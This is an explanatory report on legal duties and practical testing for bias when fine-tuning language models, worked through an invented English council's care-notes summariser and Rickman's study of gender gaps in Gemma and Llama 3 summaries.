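The two ideas can require different things of the same dataset. After post-training, Olmo 3 wrote stories in which workers were female more often than in US employment figures. A developer concerned about stereotypes might welcome more female carpenters in fiction. Under the federal order, an agency might object if the same tendency distorted an answer about how many carpenters are women. A model could satisfy both by keeping its factual answers accurate and its fiction freer, but a dataset that swaps "he" and "she" everywhere does not teach that distinction.

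### Who is responsible after fine-tuning

If an employer fine-tunes another company's general-purpose model on its own hiring records and uses it to rank applicants in Europe, the AI Act sets separate duties for the model and for the hiring system.

The original developer publishes the summary for the model. The employer becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it changes the original enough, and in its 2025 guidelines the Commission suggests a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. For example, training Olmo 3 further on all of HC4 would add only about 1.5% to the number of tokens used in pretraining, and computing power rises roughly in line with tokens when all the weights change. A company that crossed the threshold would have to name the original model but describe only the data it had added.

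*EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) notes that a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on another company's system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. The employer in this example would therefore be responsible for its hiring system's compliance with Article 10 from December 2027, including the search for bias in its hiring records. It could not pass this duty back to the original developer, even if the model was already biased when it arrived.

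California's AB 2013 counts fine-tuning that materially changes a system's performance as a substantial modification. A company that offers the fine-tuned model to the public must therefore post its own summary of the training data, even if the original developer has posted one. An employer that uses the model only internally would normally fall outside the law.

| Rule | Original model developer | Company that fine-tunes for hiring |
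|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Describes the original training data | Usually nothing; after a very large modification, describes the added data |
| EU Article 10 | No direct duty unless it also provides the hiring system | Examines and manages the data for the hiring system |
| California AB 2013 | Posts a summary if the system is public | Posts a summary if it offers the modified system to the public |
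| Colorado SB 26-189 | Documents the tool if it supplies it for such decisions | Gives notices, keeps records and provides for review |
| Federal purchasing rules | Meets the principles if it sells to an agency | Meets the principles if it sells to an agency |

This division makes each party responsible for the dataset it controls, but bias can come from either dataset, as in the toxicity experiments with RoBERTa. The employer is the only party with a duty to examine the combined system, and it knows the least about the original data. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring many model developers to tell companies that build on their models about the type, origin and curation of the training data. Developers of most open models are exempt, although some, such as the Allen Institute, publish far more than the law requires.

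## Managing fairness and transparency: a care-notes summariser worked through

An organisation that adapts another company's model usually has to find out for itself whether the result is fair. In an invented example, a council in England wants to fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to summarise its notes on older people who receive care. Social workers write the notes, which care managers have little time to read. The project is realistic, since Lepone (2025) reports that more than half of England's local authorities use tools such as language models in social work.

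The council could divide the work as follows, so that the people who build the tool do not also decide whether to release it.

| Step | Who does it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Define the decision and the possible harm | Head of adult social care, with residents and carers | Statement of use |
| Document the data | Data manager | Datasheet and data statement |
| Check coverage and labels | Analyst and senior social workers | Table of groups, report on the example summaries |
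| Compare the models | Analyst from outside the project team | Test report |
| Set limits and decide on release | Director of care | Signed limits, release decision and model card |
| Monitor | Service manager | Monthly log of errors and corrections |
| Handle complaints | Complaints officer | Case file with the note, summary and model version |
| Retest after each update | Analyst | New test report and revised model card |

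### The London study

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested this kind of tool on real records. A London local authority supplied free-text records for 3,046 older adults. Rickman took the passages in which social workers describe a person's needs and removed any that would not describe a comparable situation if the gender were changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. Rickman then used Llama 3 to correct the spelling and write a second version of each passage with the gender swapped, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith", for example. After checking that the two versions matched sentence by sentence, Rickman had 617 pairs.

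Four models summarised both versions of the 617 passages: Google's Gemma (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion), both from 2024, and two older models, BART and T5. Each model used six length limits, which produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. The two versions of each passage used every health term equally often, so any difference in the summaries came from the models.

| Words about | Gemma: women | Gemma: men | Llama 3: women | Llama 3: men |
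|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

All three of Gemma's differences were statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's were. Gemma also used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model invented a diagnosis, so the gap came mainly from summaries leaving out women's problems.

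Gemma's average gap was small, about 5% for physical health, and Rickman did not measure whether it changed anyone's care. The study is still good evidence that two models of similar size and age can differ on the same notes. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a later commentary, concludes that choosing a model is a clinical decision. It also reports that Gemma recast women's problems as emotional ones, but Rickman's counts do not support this. BART, not Gemma, used "emotional" more for women, and Gemma mentioned mental health more often for men.

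The council can't pick Llama 3 on this evidence alone, because Rickman did not fine-tune any of the models. Fine-tuning on the council's own records could introduce a gap that the original model did not have.

### Defining the decision and the harm

A manager may rely on a summary to judge how urgent a case is, even though the summariser does not allocate care itself. The likely harm is therefore allocational. If a summary plays down a woman's fall, she may get a later visit or fewer hours of help. The statement of use should name this harm and rule out some uses, such as refusing care based on a summary alone.

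It should also define an error that staff can count. The council could treat a summary as wrong if it omits or softens a need that would change the care plan. Like the opioid test for HC4, this measure is based on a decision made in the field, and a social worker can check each summary against the full note.

The tone of the summaries would be a poor substitute. Gemma's summaries were more positive about women but mentioned fewer of their health problems. The two sentiment measures Rickman used also had a correlation of only 0.09. Rickman discarded a third measure because it gave different scores to passages that differed only in gender.

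### Documenting the records

Three kinds of document would help the council explain what it has built. The first is a datasheet, which records a dataset's purpose, its contents, and how its creators collected, cleaned and labelled it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) models this document on the sheets that accompany electronic components.

The council's datasheet would state that the records cover only people who had an assessment, so anyone who never asked for help is missing. It would give the number of residents by age, sex and ethnicity, including how many have no recorded ethnicity. It would state whether residents knew that the council might train a model on their notes. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the writing of datasheets because they want a dataset's creators to reflect on their choices. They also caution that a datasheet does not verify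 what a dataset contains.

A data statement describes the language in a dataset and the people who produced it. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, set out 17 elements, including the language varieties and the demographics of the writers and annotators. Social workers write the care notes, so residents appear mostly in the social workers' words, which a count of residents would not show. If a resident speaks Bengali, the note may be an English paraphrase of what an interpreter said. The data statement should therefore describe the staff as well as the residents, and record how often staff used interpreters.

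McMillan-Major and Bender advise dataset creators to state plainly what they do not know. They also recommend publishing the documentation even when the data must stay private, as care records must.

The finished summariser needs a model card, a format that *Model Cards for Model Reporting (2018)* introduced to let people compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation (2022)* explains that the card should cover out-of-scope uses and give results for each group and combinations of groups. The council's card might say that the tool summarises notes on people over 65 for trained staff, and that nobody has tested it on hospital records. It would also give error rates for women and men in each ethnic group, with the number of cases each rate is based on.

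Many developers don't report results by group. *What's documented in AI? (2024)*, a study of 32,000 model cards, found that the evaluations in them tend to report overall figures. Suppose the summariser makes errors for 15% of residents in a group that makes up 2% of the total, and for 10% of the rest. The overall error rate would be 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 15% = 10.1%, which would hide the group's higher rate.

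### What the council can learn about the original model

A model card also has a heading for training data, but according to the suggested prompts, which Ghosh and Wilson reproduce, this "may not be possible to provide in practice". For the original model, the council would depend on what the developer has disclosed.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each about a piece of information the company could disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The scores are not directly comparable, because only nine indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter.

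The scores for training data were among the lowest. Companies earned an average of 31% of the points for disclosing how they acquired their data and 15% for disclosing its properties. The properties score has five indicators: the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether outsiders can access it, and whether outsiders could recreate it. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on all five. Meta disclosed only the size, while IBM scored full marks. The index covers each company's flagship model, so Google's zero is for Gemini, not Gemma.

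Developers who release a model's weights are not always open about its data. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), developers of open-weight models scored higher on average, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data.

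None of the five indicators covers which groups the text describes or whose writing the filters removed, so even a perfect score would not answer the council's main question. The council could choose a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3, but it could hardly inspect trillions of tokens for descriptions of older women. It is more practical to state in the model card what the developer has not disclosed, and to test the model's summaries.

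### Checking coverage and labels

The council can inspect its own records, but finding bias in free text is difficult. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* describes one of the more complete methods, which uses word lists to measure how often each group appears, filters out stereotyped sentences, and balances the groups through counterfactual augmentation.

Word lists could easily mislead the council. A note about a widow may use "he" for her late husband, her son and her doctor. The researchers warn that some published lists treat "nurse" as a word for women, which would count every nurse's visit as a mention of a woman. The council's case system is a better source for simple counts because it already records each resident's sex and, for many, their ethnicity. The council still needs people to read a sample of notes and judge how they portray each group.

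Cleaning the text may not make the model fairer, either. The researchers fine-tuned several models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on text they had cleaned, and the models did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks. They also point out that many studies overlook the effect of fine-tuning itself. If the council only compared the original model with one trained on cleaned notes, it could not tell whether a change came from the cleaning or the extra training. It should therefore train a second copy on the uncleaned notes as a control.

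The labels here, the example summaries in the training data, will be biased if social workers have tended to write that women "manage well" and men "cannot cope" when their needs are the same. To check this, the council could ask senior social workers to summarise a set of notes, giving half of them the female version of each note and the other half the male version. If they omit more needs from the female versions, the past summaries probably have the same fault. The council could then commission new example summaries, each covering every need on a list that two assessors have agreed beforehand.

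### Comparing the models

The analyst should give the original model and both fine-tuned copies the same notes, prompt and length limit. The test notes must come from residents whose records the council did not use in training.

As in hiring, the analyst needs two tests. The first swaps the gender in each note and compares the summaries, which isolates the effect of gender. It can't reveal extra errors for residents whose notes came through an interpreter, because that is true of both versions of the note. To find those errors, the analyst has to compare real residents who used an interpreter with those who didn't, which takes far more records.

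Rickman's models did not produce identical summaries when run again, so the analyst should also summarise each unswapped note twice and measure how much the summaries differ by chance.

### How many records the test needs

Suppose that the council wants to detect a difference between an error rate of 10% in one group and 15% in another. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

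cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15:

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

If a group makes up 2% of the records, the council needs about 680 ÷ 0.02 = 34,000 records to find 680 from that group. The authority in Rickman's study had records for 3,046 older adults, and 2% of them is about 61 people, far fewer than the 680 needed.

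Reading more summaries from the larger group helps a little. With four comparison cases for every case from the small group, about 470 from the small group would be enough, but the council would still need 23,500 records to find them. Several councils could pool their results, provided they use the same definition of an error.

A test with swapped notes needs fewer cases because each note serves as its own comparison. Suppose the model makes an error only in the female version of 7% of notes and only in the male version of 2%. The difference is again five points, but the usual formula for paired data gives a required sample of about 280 pairs. Rickman's 617 pairs would be more than enough. Swapping works well for gender, where changing a few words is often enough. It is harder for ethnicity, because a realistic swap might involve changing the resident's name, language, diet and family arrangements.

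If a group is too small for any of these tests, the model card should list the group's error rate as unknown. Reporting "no significant difference" for 61 people would give readers reassurance that the test cannot support.

### Who judges the summaries

With 680 cases per group, someone has to read 1,360 summaries alongside the original notes. The council could use another language model as the judge instead, but Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, show why this is risky. They collected 29,256 answers to mental health questions from invented patients. Three models then judged whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, to see a doctor, or to seek tests or a specialist.

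The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a common minimum for human annotators is 0.6. The judges' average was 0.118. Two of them gave the same verdict on tests and specialists for 97.58% of answers, but their kappa was zero because both almost always answered no.

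Errors in summaries are also fairly rare, so the same thing could happen to the council. Suppose each of two judges flags 2% of summaries, but never the same ones. They agree on 96% of the summaries, but chance alone would produce 96.08% agreement (0.98² + 0.02²), so kappa is slightly below zero.

The choice of judge also changed the findings. By one judge's ratings of the same set of answers, patients who wrote with little detail received more advice to see a doctor than patients who wrote carefully, while by another's they received less. Both differences were statistically significant. The advice did not differ significantly by gender or race. The study also looked for false statements and omissions, and across all its measures, significant demographic differences appeared only with certain pairings of answering model and judge.

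Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree. The judges in this study were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and larger ones might agree better. Even judges that agree could be wrong, since they could share a bias. The council should have two trained social workers read the summaries in the main test, without knowing which model wrote them. It could then use a model judge to screen later batches, but only after checking it against the social workers' decisions for each group.

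### Setting limits for release

The director of care should set the limits before seeing any results, because it is easy to find a reason to accept a number after the work is finished. A limit on the gap between groups is the obvious one. With 680 cases in each group and an error rate of 10% in both, the margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 680) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

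A test of this size could therefore support a rule that the gap, including the margin of error, must be below five points, but not a limit of two points. The director should also require that no group's error rate be higher than with the original model. Otherwise, the council could meet the five-point limit by making the summaries worse for men.

Some errors matter even when they are too rare to affect the averages. BART used the word "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. In one case, it added a sentence saying that a woman continued to make unwise decisions about her care. Rickman argues that a single sentence like this could influence a care professional. The council could keep a short list of serious errors, such as an omitted fall or an unsupported remark about someone's judgment, and delay release until it has investigated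 each one.

If the model fails, the council can fix the examples and test again, use the original model without fine-tuning if that passes, or abandon the project. When it decides whether to release the model, the council should record which limits the model met, who signed the decision and which groups remain untested.

### Monitoring and complaints

After release, the service manager should have staff compare a random sample of summaries with the full notes every month. If they check 50 from each of two groups, they will need nearly 14 months to reach 680 per group. The checks can catch a sudden failure, but they will be slow to reveal a gap of five points.

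Social workers' corrections in everyday use are a faster signal, and the system should log them by the resident's sex, age and ethnicity. But a low number of corrections is ambiguous, because busy staff may accept a summary without checking it, or may have the same biases as the model about who needs help.

Residents can notice errors that staff miss, but only if they see the summaries. The council should send each resident a copy, in a language and format they can use, and explain how to challenge it. A resident can notice that her summary leaves out a fall, but she has no way to know how the model would have described a man with the same needs.

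The complaints officer should first correct the record and have someone reconsider any care decision that relied on it. The analyst can then run the male and female versions of the note several times each to see whether gender made a difference. The council has to store the original summary with the model version and settings, since a new run may not reproduce the error. The tool may still serve a group poorly even if that group makes few complaints, because people with dementia or little English may find it hardest to complain.

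### Retesting after an update

After Rickman's study appeared, Google pointed out that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*. The reply is fair because a newer version may have lost the bias, but that version may also have gained a new one. Llama 3's good result can't be assumed to hold for Llama 4 either.

The council should therefore repeat the tests whenever it changes the original model, the training records, the prompt or the length limit. Reusing the old test notes lets the analyst compare versions, but developers will gradually tune the tool to them, so the analyst should also add new notes each time. The council should keep the old version in service until the new one passes.

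### What the standards add

Formal standards help mainly with organisation. The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which sorts the work into four functions. For the council, "map" would cover the statement of use, "measure" the tests, "manage" the response to what they find, and "govern" who is responsible throughout. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, and outside auditors can certify organisations that meet them. Certification would show that the council has a process for finding and handling risks, but not that its summaries treat women and men alike.

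Another international document, ISO/IEC TR 24027, deals with bias directly. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* quotes its definition of data bias as data properties that, if left unaddressed, lead to systems that "perform better or worse for different groups". The definition is useful because it focuses on performance. But the paper concludes that standards and codes of practice lack concrete guidance on finding bias in unstructured text, so the council would still have to design its own tests. Any legal duties apply in addition to these voluntary standards.

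### Costs and open questions

The main expense is people's time. If a social worker needs 15 minutes to check a summary against the note, two readers would spend a combined 680 hours each checking all 1,360 summaries, or about 18 weeks of full-time work for one person. That covers one comparison between two groups for one model. Testing the original model and both fine-tuned copies would triple the time. Automated word counts are much cheaper. Rickman ran the models on a consumer graphics card and published the code, along with about 400 invented care notes that other researchers can use.

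A small council could reduce the cost by first using word counts on swapped notes to reject any model with a clear gap. It could also share the reading with neighbouring councils. If it can't afford to have people check the summaries at all, it has a good reason not to use them in decisions about care.

The council cannot determine by testing how large a gap is acceptable. A limit of five percentage points could still allow errors for 10% of men and 14% of women, and residents may reasonably object to that. Comparing the summaries with the notes also cannot reveal needs that a social worker never wrote down. If staff ask men about pain more often than they ask women, even a faithful summary will preserve the difference, and the council would have to change how it assesses people to correct it.
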